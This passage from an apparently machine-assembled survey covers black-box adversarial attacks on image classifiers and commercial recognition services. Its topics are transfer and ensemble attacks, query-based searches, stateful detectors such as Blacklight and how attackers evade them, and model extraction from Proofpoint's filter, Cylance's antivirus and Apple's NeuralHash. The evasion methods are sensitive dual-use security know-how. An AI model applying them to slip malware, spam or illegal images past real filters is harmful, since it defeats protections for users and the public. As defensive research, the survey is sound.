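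The task was also small, and the attacks changed the images a lot. All three used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 common in work on photographs. People can still read a black-and-white digit after such a change. On a network that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, 22.35 percent of adversarial examples transferred at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22 percent at 0.5, so a modestly smaller budget could have made the attack look much weaker.

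After attacking Amazon's model, the researchers found that Amazon's public documentation identified it as logistic regression. In their tests on MNIST, adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions at rates above 94 percent, even when the models shared no training images. The lowest rate between neural networks was 49 percent. An attacker who read the documentation first would have picked a logistic regression as the substitute, and with 800 queries would have fooled the service 96 percent of the time instead of 87 percent.

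Papernot and colleagues tried to protect the Google model by adding adversarial examples to its training data. Attacks built with a new substitute fooled the retrained model 94.2 percent of the time after three rounds and every time after six. This was a crude form of adversarial training, because the service didn't let customers generate new adversarial examples during training. So they tested the proper form on a local network, and compared attacks built with a substitute to attacks that used the network's own weights.

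| Budget in training | Budget of the attack | Success using the target's weights | Success using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training on small changes mostly produced gradient masking, so the one-step attack fooled the target more often when computed on the substitute than when computed on the target itself. Keeping the weights of such a model secret therefore does not protect it against this attack. Training on larger changes made the model fairly robust. With a budget of 0.3 in training and 0.4 in the attack, the attacker also did worse without the weights than with them, so secrecy added some protection.

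### Photographs, and wrong answers of the attacker's choosing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, worked with ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and sent the target no queries while building the attack. They first tested attacks between five public networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples built on one network fooled each of the others 61 to 95 percent of the time. For the targeted attack, they chose wrong labels far in meaning from the right ones, and at most 4 percent of the examples produced the chosen label on another network.

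An experiment on one photograph suggests why. Liu and colleagues took a plane through the image, spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction, and recorded how each network labelled the points on it. Across the whole plane, each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. An attacker can easily leave the correct label's region in such a plane, but most labels the attacker might choose as a target don't occur there.

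Their solution was to attack several surrogates at once, which is called an ensemble attack. If $J_i(x^*)_{y^*}$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label $y^*$ for the altered image $x^*$, the attacker looks for the image that maximises

$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x^*)_{y^*},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. With four surrogates and equal weights, a change that convinces only one of them can't raise the average much above a quarter. The search therefore favours changes that work on all four, and these are more likely to work on a fifth. Liu and colleagues held out each network in turn as the target and used the other four as surrogates.

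| Target | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The three ResNets are versions of one design, so every ensemble used to attack one of them included the other two. The ensemble used against GoogLeNet had no model of similar design, and targeted attacks succeeded least often on GoogLeNet. Targeted attacks may also succeed less often on a secret model with an unusual design, though five networks are too few to establish this.

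These attacks also changed the images a good deal. The targeted ensemble attack typically changed a colour value by about 30 steps out of 255. The five networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the formula from Demontis and colleagues implies that an attack must change an image a lot to transfer between them.

Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew neither its models nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Most of the untargeted examples succeeded. Of the targeted examples from a single surrogate, 57 percent drew labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2 percent drew labels close to the chosen one. The ensemble raised these figures to 76 and 18 percent. For example, they altered a picture of a rosehip so that it would be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist shrine, and Clarifai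 returned labels including "Buddha" and "temple". The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough, and the 18 percent represents 18 images. Still, Clarifai had chosen the data, the labels and the model, so the result doesn't depend on the favourable conditions of the earlier attacks.

The difficulty of targeted attacks protects a service only if its classifier has many possible labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that most classifiers in computer security have two, such as "malicious" and "harmless". With two labels, any misclassification produces the label the attacker wants, so an untargeted attack is enough.

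### Laboratory rules on commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on finished products in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). They attacked image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun), using 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack method on 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained or fine-tuned the surrogates on only about 5,000 images and didn't use the services' answers to improve the surrogates.

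The attacks were hard to score because a commercial service returns several labels with confidence scores, and may call a baseball "sports" or "sphere". Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. An untargeted attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained. A targeted attack succeeded if a label for the surrogate's wrong answer appeared, even if the correct label was there too.

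| Service | Untargeted, average | Targeted, average | Untargeted, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages are for an attacker who picks a ResNet surrogate and an attack method at random. Mao and colleagues warn against using them to rank the services. The confidence threshold was 50 percent for Google and AWS but 10 percent for the other two. The untargeted rates also include any photographs that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

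The 7.1 percent on AWS is far below the 96 percent that Papernot and colleagues achieved on Amazon's other service. The difference can't all be credited to secrecy, because although the data and labels were now Amazon's own, the task was also harder, the changes were mostly smaller, and the attackers no longer trained the surrogate on the target's answers. Still, the 96 percent can't be taken as typical of commercial classifiers.

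The last column of the table is the hardest result to explain by weaknesses that models share. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by a tenth of its range, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on all four services. Untargeted success correlated with the Euclidean length of the change at over 0.8, and this noise has the greatest length its per-pixel limit allows. Some apparent transfer may therefore be sensitivity to noise, which an attacker can exploit without knowing anything about the model. Because the surrogate filtered the noise, the test doesn't show how well unselected noise would have done.

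The length of the perturbation may also explain why simpler attacks worked better than more refined ones. The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled the services more often than its many-step version did, and about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Earlier laboratory work had found the same ranking.

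Other rules for choosing a surrogate failed. Earlier work had found that VGG networks made the best surrogates, but no design was clearly best against the commercial services. Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet made it about 5 percentage points more accurate. This did not improve every attack, although a more accurate surrogate would be expected to resemble the target more closely. On photographs, pretraining improved targeted attacks by about 2 points and made untargeted ones worse by about as much. In a second task, guessing a person's gender from a face, it helped in both directions.

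The preference for simple surrogates, which Demontis and colleagues had supported, held up no better. The depth of a ResNet made no difference on photographs. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by nearly 8 points. Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues measured how much the surrogate's loss varied with the training sample, so these results don't cleanly refute the earlier finding. But an attacker can easily choose a surrogate's depth, and depth was a poor guide. Mao and colleagues conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

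### Choosing among public surrogates

Trial and error on the target uses up queries, so an attacker would prefer to do most of it on other models. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) tested how far this is possible with 48 public ImageNet models. They measured how large a change each attack needed, instead of how often it succeeded within a fixed limit on the size of the change. An attacker using a robust surrogate has to make large changes, which then fool weaker targets whether or not their direction was well chosen.

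They compared each transfer attack with a white-box attack and with a query-based attack that needed no surrogate and used 2,000 queries. If $\bar d$ is the average size of change that an attack needs to fool the target, the score is

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{white-box}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate was as useful to the attacker as the target's weights, and a score of 0 means it gave no advantage over using queries alone. Maho and colleagues excluded surrogates from the same family of designs as the target.

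| How the attacker chooses | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| at random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| by similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| by tests on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| by both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

These scores are for the best of three attack methods. On average, using a single random surrogate was worse than using none. Maho and colleagues rate each surrogate with a score called FiT, which is the product of two measures. The first is the surrogate's similarity to the target. To measure it, the attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target and compares its labels with the surrogate's. The second is how well the surrogate's adversarial examples work on other models. The attacker makes an adversarial direction on the surrogate and checks how far they must go along it to fool the rest of their collection.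 They can repeat this second test for every photograph.

The choice of surrogate makes a visible difference to the images. The attacker had to change a photograph of a mouse by an average of 8.13 steps out of 255 to fool one target with the surrogate that FiT picked, compared with 35.9 with a random surrogate and 87.8 with the worst.

Nearly all of the gain came from the tests that do not query the target, since adding queries with the 200 photographs raised the score only from 0.38 to 0.40. Restricting queries therefore does little to hinder an attacker who has a good collection of public models. A defence that looks for suspiciously similar inputs would also have little reason to flag the 200 queries, because they are unaltered photographs. Even three randomly chosen surrogates did slightly better than one carefully chosen surrogate.

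Secrecy still forced the attacker to make larger changes. On one target, half of the white-box attacks succeeded with a change of 0.19 steps or less, while the query-based attack needed 9.7 to reach the same rate. Given this gap, an attack with a score of 0.64 still needs changes many times larger than an attacker with the weights would make. Whether this offers any protection depends on whether someone is looking and would notice the changes.

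All 48 targets were public models with the same 1,000 labels. An attacker targeting a commercial service would first have to match the service's labels to those of the surrogates, as Mao and colleagues did by hand. The scores also depend on the attacker using the smallest change in the chosen direction that fools the target, which takes a few more queries per image to find. An attacker with only one attempt has to guess the size of the change, and guessing high to be safe makes the change easier to see.

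## Attacks by query, and what an attacker pays when no surrogate works

With a surrogate, an attacker can try a million changes to an image on their own computer, and the target's owner sees nothing until the attacker submits the final image. If the surrogate predicts the target badly, the attacker has to experiment on the target itself. Each trial then costs money, takes time and leaves a record that the owner can examine. How well secrecy protects an unusual model therefore depends on how many trials an attack needs and what the owner does with the records.

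### Searching with scores and with labels

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient one input value at a time:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+\delta e_i) - f(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta},$$

where $f$ is the score, $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value and $\delta$ is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a complete gradient takes about 300,000 queries. The first attack of this type averaged more than two million queries per ImageNet photograph, as Suya, Chi and colleagues report in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019). Later attacks such as NES (short for natural evolution strategies) change all the values at once in random directions and average the directions, giving more weight to those that raised the score most. The estimate is rough, but it takes far fewer queries.

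*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. The attack covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square, always using nearly the whole perturbation budget. It queries the target after each change and keeps the change only if the correct label's score falls relative to that of its closest rival. The squares shrink over time. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet models, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method.

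Hiding a model's scores and returning only a label does not prevent query attacks, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian, and moves it towards the image to be disguised, such as a photograph of a cat. At each step it tries a small random move sideways and a small move towards the cat, and keeps them only if the target still labels the result a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat in the picture, which the model still labelled a Dalmatian. Running the attack until it could make no further progress took 1.2 million queries on a ResNet-50 network, though far fewer were enough to make the change barely visible.

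Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brand names and one that recognizes celebrities' faces, using only the top label. Most images needed much larger changes than on public ImageNet models, and some had slight visible noise. The researchers showed five successes for each model, which is enough to establish that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often it does.

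*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) cut the number of queries by getting more information out of each label. It first finds a point $x$ on the target's decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly and a wrongly labelled image. From there it tries $B$ small random moves $u_b$ and computes

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the target gives the label the attacker wants and $-1$ if it doesn't. The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the attack succeeds. The attack steps that way, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats. The table shows the typical (median) change that an ImageNet photograph still needed after a given number of queries, in steps out of 255.

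| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any wrong label | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJump | any wrong label | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | one chosen label | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump | one chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can get the change below the common budget of 8 steps with a few thousand queries. If the attacker wants a chosen label, the change is still easy to see even after 20,000 queries.

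*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the NES attack, one that uses the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. Both aimed for a chosen wrong label and could change the image by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with only labels. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJump, which also needs only labels, had a median of 12,625 on ImageNet. A better search method therefore seems to have removed most of the protection that hiding scores gave against NES, though the comparison is loose because HopSkipJump measures the size of a change differently.

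### How many queries a surrogate saves

Suya and colleagues combined surrogates and queries in what they call a hybrid attack. The attacker makes an adversarial example on a group of surrogates and submits it to the target. If it fails, the attacker starts a query-based search from that example instead of from the original image.

On CIFAR-10, 63.6 percent of the examples transferred at once, although the researchers had chosen the wrong label that should be hardest to reach. The average number of queries needed per adversarial example fell from 1,203 to 276. Part of this reduction came from photographs whose surrogate examples had failed to transfer. For those, the search took 781 queries when it started from the surrogate's example and 2,143 when it started from the original photograph. On ImageNet, only 3.4 percent transferred, and the average fell much less, from 18,797 queries to 14,430.

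If a share $t$ of the examples transfers and a search from a failed example takes $Q$ queries, the average cost is about

$$C = 1 + (1-t)\,Q.$$

For ImageNet, with $Q$ = 14,939, this gives 14,432, almost exactly the measured figure. A less useful surrogate increases the number of queries needed, because fewer examples transfer and those that fail make worse starting points.

These two datasets differ in more than the transfer rate. Suya and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping each target fixed and changing only the surrogates. They used two CIFAR-10 targets, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and two search methods.

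| Target | Surrogates | Transfer rate | Queries saved, AutoZOOM | Queries saved, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 63.6% | 77% | 69% |
| ordinary | adversarially trained | 18.4% | 36% | 31% |
| adversarially trained | adversarially trained | 40.7% | 21% | 32% |
| adversarially trained | ordinary | 10.1% | 4% | 1% |

For both targets, surrogates saved fewer queries when the transfer rate was lower, and ordinary surrogates saved almost none against the adversarially trained target. An owner whose model resembles no available surrogate can therefore hope to make the attacker use as many queries as a search without a surrogate would need. The attacker also has to guess which type of surrogate to use, because none of the 31 combinations that Suya and colleagues tried worked well on both targets. A few trial submissions would help the attacker choose.

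Two other ways of using the surrogates worked less well. Steering the search by the surrogates' gradients looked hopeless because those gradients were almost perpendicular to the target's. Retraining the surrogates on the target's answers during the search raised the transfer rate on MNIST from 61 percent to over 74, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 66 percent to 41 or less. Suya and colleagues suspect that the queries are too similar to learn from, since they are near-copies of a few images. Papernot and colleagues had trained their substitutes on digits, using more varied queries.

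These averages apply to an attacker who has to alter every image in a set. An attacker who can choose which images to alter needs far fewer queries. Among the ImageNet photographs that didn't transfer, the easiest tenth took 1,522 queries each, about a tenth of the overall average. The attacker can partly identify the easy ones from the target's score for each failed example. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, ten further successes took 1,248 queries when Suya and colleagues attacked the most promising photographs first, and 26,336 in random order. This method requires a choice of images, so it can help a spammer with a thousand pictures but not someone who has to get their own face past a check.

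### What the queries cost in money and time

Most of these attacks cost little in query fees. According to Feng, Fawaz and colleagues in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), companies such as Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At those prices, the 927 queries that a good surrogate saved on CIFAR-10 would cost about a dollar. An attacker with no surrogate would pay $19 to $28 for an ImageNet example with a chosen wrong label. Only a full Boundary Attack, which takes 1.2 million queries and would cost $1,200 or more, would deter many attackers.

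Rate limits make the attacker wait as well as pay for queries. Suppose a service accepts 500 images a day from each account. The hybrid attack on CIFAR-10 would take one day, and the attack without a surrogate would take three. The 18,797 queries for an ImageNet photograph would take 38 days, or one day with 38 accounts. A much lower limit would drive away customers with many images to process, so a rate limit alone is a weak defence wherever accounts are easy to get.

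An owner can do better by looking at what the queries contain. A query-based attack sends hundreds or thousands of versions of the same image, which few honest customers do.

### Detecting similar queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued that defenders should use this difference. Its detector keeps a history of each account's queries, compares each new image with the most similar earlier ones, and bans the account if the match is too close. But an attacker can open another account and continue where the last one stopped. When Li and colleagues allowed this, between 78 and 100 percent of attacks on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded.

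Blacklight, a system by Li and colleagues, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. It reduces every image to a short fingerprint, so the comparison takes only milliseconds. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which contains 3,072 values, Blacklight rounds the values coarsely, slides a window of 20 values along them, and uses a one-way function to turn the contents of each of the 3,053 windows into a number. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so two versions of an image usually share most of their fingerprint. If more than 25 numbers match those of any one earlier query, Blacklight rejects the query.

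The function also includes a random secret, called a salt, which the owner replaces whenever the stored fingerprints are cleared, for example once a day. An attacker who knows everything about Blacklight except the salt can't calculate which windows will be in the fingerprint. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secret, since the owner can easily replace it.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image collections with five attacks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within two to seven queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 queries, because that attack starts far from the original image and its early queries differ more. Blacklight recognised 62 to 95 percent of the individual queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 95 percent in the others. When it refused the queries it recognised, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. Fewer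 than one in 1,000 ordinary test images triggered a refusal. An attacker who stopped at every refusal and waited for Blacklight to clear its fingerprints, which it did daily, would have needed 1,092 days with the fastest attack.

If these results had held up, low transfer would have helped a model's owner a great deal. Blacklight needs at least two similar images to recognise an attack, so it misses a transfer attack that works on the first try. Against the CIFAR-10 model of Suya and colleagues, almost two thirds of the examples would have got through this way. Only an attacker whose surrogate fails has to send the long series of similar queries that Blacklight catches. Li and colleagues and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* therefore both propose combining their detectors with a separate defence against transfer.

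### Attacks that learn from refusals

Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can use the defence's refusals to evade it. The attacker learns whether two images were too similar by seeing whether a query is refused or answered. After some trial queries, they can space the rest just far enough apart to get answers. If the defence still refuses one, they draw another at random. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the owner uses, or whether there is one.

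They modified six query-based attacks in this way and ran them against Blacklight and three other detectors. The table shows results for ImageNet photographs with Blacklight switched on throughout. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

| Attack | Target returns | Goal | Success, original attack | Success, modified attack | Queries per success |
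|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | one chosen label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | scores | any wrong label | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | label | any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | label | one chosen label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | label | any wrong label | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

NES needed about as many queries as the median of 10,213 that Li and colleagues had measured with no defence. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight raised the number of queries NES needed from about 900 to about 1,500, which added less than a dollar to the cost of the attack. The largest cost increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

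That last figure is probably too low, because the query counts leave out failed attacks. Half of the HopSkipJump attacks failed, and the researchers allowed each attack up to 100,000 queries. If every failed attack had used all 100,000, each success would have taken about 128,000 queries, costing up to $190. Blacklight therefore still slowed attackers who saw only labels and wanted a particular wrong answer, but it did little against those who saw scores or would accept any wrong answer.

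Adjusting Blacklight didn't make it effective again. When Feng and colleagues set it to also refuse images less similar to earlier queries, wrongful refusals rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent of ordinary queries, and every modified attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. When they ran Blacklight together with a second detector, attacks succeeded 63 to 95 percent of the time. An owner could return random labels instead of refusals so that the attacker learns less, but then a customer who sends the same picture twice might get a wrong answer the second time. An attacker could also resend a picture to get it misclassified, without having to alter it.

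Feng and colleagues also attacked the detector that closes accounts. The simplest method was to run the original attacks and replace each closed account. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump used 21 accounts on average, SurFree three and the Square Attack two, including one account used to find out how the defence worked. The detector closes an account after about 50 similar queries. A lower limit would help the defence but would also catch too many honest customers.

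The detectors have remained vulnerable since. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much such a system can detect for a given rate of false alarms, which suggests that Blacklight's settings are not the only problem. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that a label-only attack with some added randomness evaded Blacklight every time on ImageNet at the standard settings.

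Researchers still propose new detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists Blacklight among the defences that attackers have bypassed. It also notes that a security camera could set off any detector based on similarity, because it repeatedly sends almost the same picture. The paper describes an alternative that looks for images on which the target's two highest scores are nearly equal, since query-based attacks spend much of their time near a decision boundary. But an attacker who has reached the boundary has almost finished, so the alarm may come too late.

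All of these tests used detectors with published designs. A company could secretly combine query similarity with payment details, network addresses and account age. Feng and colleagues' method would still apply if the system visibly refused queries, but it would not help if the company recorded suspicious queries, kept answering, and closed the account a week later.

### A model of failed attempts and closed accounts

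A simple model shows how the transfer rate and detection work together. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that each failure leads the owner to close the account with probability $d$, and that all attempts are independent. Let $s$ be the chance of succeeding before the account closes. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, keeps the account and is back where they started, so

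$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

If each attempt uses one account and succeeds with probability $s$, an attacker needs $1/s$ accounts on average for one success. An attacker with a good surrogate, whose attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, needs about 1.7 accounts, while one with a poor surrogate, whose attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, needs 20.

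| Chance that a failure closes the account | Success with one account, $p$ = 0.6 | Success with one account, $p$ = 0.05 | Accounts per success, $p$ = 0.6 | Accounts per success, $p$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 84% | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 94% | 34% | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 75% | 10% | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 60% | 5% | 1.7 | 20 |

In the first row, the poor surrogate hardly matters, because failures cost so little that the attacker can keep trying. In the last row, the poor surrogate makes the attack twelve times as expensive. An unusual secret model therefore gives little protection unless the owner also notices failures and acts on them.

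The price of an account matters just as much. With a 10 percent chance of closure, the attacker needs 1.8 more accounts on average with the poor surrogate. That adds 18 cents if an account requires only a new email address and costs 10 cents, but over $900 if it requires a verified identity and costs $500 on the black market. For an attacker who has only one account and can't buy another, such as a customer trying to deceive their own bank, the poor surrogate lowers the chance of success from 94 to 34 percent.

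These figures are too favourable to the attacker if failures are correlated. In the extreme case, a given surrogate's examples either always work on the target or never do. The attacker with the poor surrogate then has a 5 percent chance instead of 34, and new accounts don't help. The attacker needs a different surrogate. In less extreme cases, varying the surrogate between attempts also helps.

An attacker who can reuse a success needs only one. Someone who has disguised a banned picture may be able to post it a thousand times, which spreads the loss of 2.9 accounts to about 0.003 per use. If every use needs a fresh success, the attacker keeps losing accounts. Each success then uses up $d(1-p)/p$ accounts on average, which is 0.07 with the good surrogate and 1.9 with the poor one. A thousand successes would take about 68 accounts in the first case and 1,900 in the second. Poor transfer therefore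 hurts attackers most when they need many separate successes. An owner can try to force this on them by blocking each adversarial example once it is discovered.

The protection from poor transfer is also limited, because an attacker whose examples almost never transfer can switch to a query-based search, which needs no surrogate. If that search takes 1,000 queries and escapes detection, a transfer rate of one in 10,000 protects the owner no better than one in 1,000.

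### Spreading the cost over many targets

A transfer attack can also be worth making because the same adversarial example can be used against many targets. Suppose someone spends $5,000 on computing and labour to make one, and submitting it costs almost nothing. Against one service, a success costs at least $5,000. If they submit it to 500 services and it fools 60 percent of them, each success costs about $17. If it fools only 5 percent, each success costs $200, still far less than with a single target.

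A query-based attack doesn't get cheaper in this way, because the attacker has to pay for a new search at each target unless an example found on one happens to transfer to the next. A model that shares few weaknesses with others therefore has some protection beyond its low transfer rate, since attackers have to work on it separately and many won't find that worth the trouble. A bank or a border agency can't count on this, because fooling its model may be worth more than the $5,000. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, expect attacks built on public models to become the most common kind because they are the cheapest.

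Spreading an attack over many services also hides it. An attacker who doesn't care which service they fool can submit one image to each until one succeeds. With a transfer rate of 5 percent, they would need 20 services on average. A detector that compares queries within one company would find nothing to match, unless the companies shared their query fingerprints.

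## Secret models that leaked from products

An attacker who has no good surrogate and can't make many queries may still be able to get the target model, or a close copy, from a product that uses it. Researchers call this model extraction. Between 2019 and 2021, they did it to a mail filter, an antivirus program and Apple's system for recognising illegal images.

### Proofpoint's mail filter

Proofpoint sells companies a spam filter. One of its engines, MLX, scored each message, and the filter wrote scores into the message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Anyone who collected enough scored messages had the training data for a copy. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could study such a copy and then write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. Papernot and colleagues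 had trained their substitute for MetaMind's network in much the same way, but from labels, which contain less information than scores.

Researchers presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, according to the references in OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634*. NIST published it as an official vulnerability on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint had kept the model secret, but it sent the model's scores out with the mail, and anyone who collected them could use them to uncover the model.

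Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the risk low, at 3.7 out of 10. The researchers had copied an interim score that the filter didn't use directly to block spam, and MLX played no part in detecting viruses. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers ran a second, newer engine that a copy of MLX would not reproduce, and this engine adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time.

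The argument about updates is plausible, but Proofpoint gave no figures on how quickly a copy lost its value. Attacks often transfer between models trained on different data, so a copy could remain a useful surrogate after the original changed. The per-recipient engine is a better answer, because an attacker would have to collect scores for each person they want to reach.

Customers could stop the leak by changing their settings. The scores reached outsiders only when a customer's mail system returned undeliverable messages with the headers still attached. Proofpoint recommended a setting that prevents this, and told customers that they could also remove the header containing the scores. Removing it did not affect the filtering. Customers mostly used the header to see how the filter had scored their mail, so many could have removed it with little inconvenience.

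### Cylance's antivirus program

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. The program ran on customers' machines, so anyone with a copy could take it apart. The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber did so and found that the model had a strong bias towards a particular computer game. According to Skylight's summary, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, adding certain text to a malicious file was enough to make the model classify it as harmless, without any change to the malicious code.

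Skylight called this a universal bypass because the same addition worked on most files. It had to be found only once, whereas the changes that fool an image classifier usually have to be computed separately for each picture.

The reported success rates differ. In its summary, Skylight claims success with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384, while SecurityWeek puts the figure for the 384 files at over 83 percent. In many cases the score moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless). Cylance's own tests showed a success rate of 50 percent, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the difference unimportant because even at 50 percent an attacker would need little effort to find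 a version that worked.

*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without first telling Cylance. Cylance patched the program three days later. The publication date shows when Cylance learned of the leak, but not how long the model had stayed secret, because a criminal who had taken the program apart earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet.

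BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component in certain circumstances. The company added tamper checks to the part of the program that reads a file's features, strengthened the model to detect when a few features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In a second statement, in September, BlackBerry (2019) described a test in which the firm SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and some others. The updated program caught every altered file.

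BlackBerry had commissioned that test from SE Labs, which checked only whether known tricks still worked on the new model. Skylight had found its trick by taking the old model apart, and BlackBerry shipped the new one to the same customers' machines, where anyone could take it apart too. CERT expected the patch to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this view on neural networks that recognise images, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files were equally easy to manipulate. CERT also thought Skylight's method of recovering features would probably work on other companies' products.

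Cylance responded quickly, but its response didn't undo the leak as fully as replacing a leaked cryptographic key would, because what Skylight learned about how Cylance's program reads files could still help the next person who examined it.

### NeuralHash and its collisions

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check the photos users uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. It would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code that stays the same or similar when the image is resized or compressed, and compare it with the hashes of known illegal images. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network on the user's own device to produce a 96-bit code.

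An attacker might fool such a system by altering an illegal image so that its hash no longer matches, or by altering an innocent image so that it has the same hash as an illegal one, which is called a collision. Sending someone enough colliding images might get that person reported to the police. A collision is a very demanding targeted attack, because the attacker needs one particular hash out of $2^{96}$ possible ones.

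*Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) notes that NeuralHash had been part of the iPhone's operating system since version 14.3, which Apple released in December 2020. The network stayed unknown for about eight months, mainly because nobody outside Apple seems to have been looking for it. On 17 August 2021, within weeks of the announcement, a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar posted a working reconstruction. Another user, Cory Cornelius, then produced a collision, as OSNews recounts, and Schneier had reported it by 18 August.

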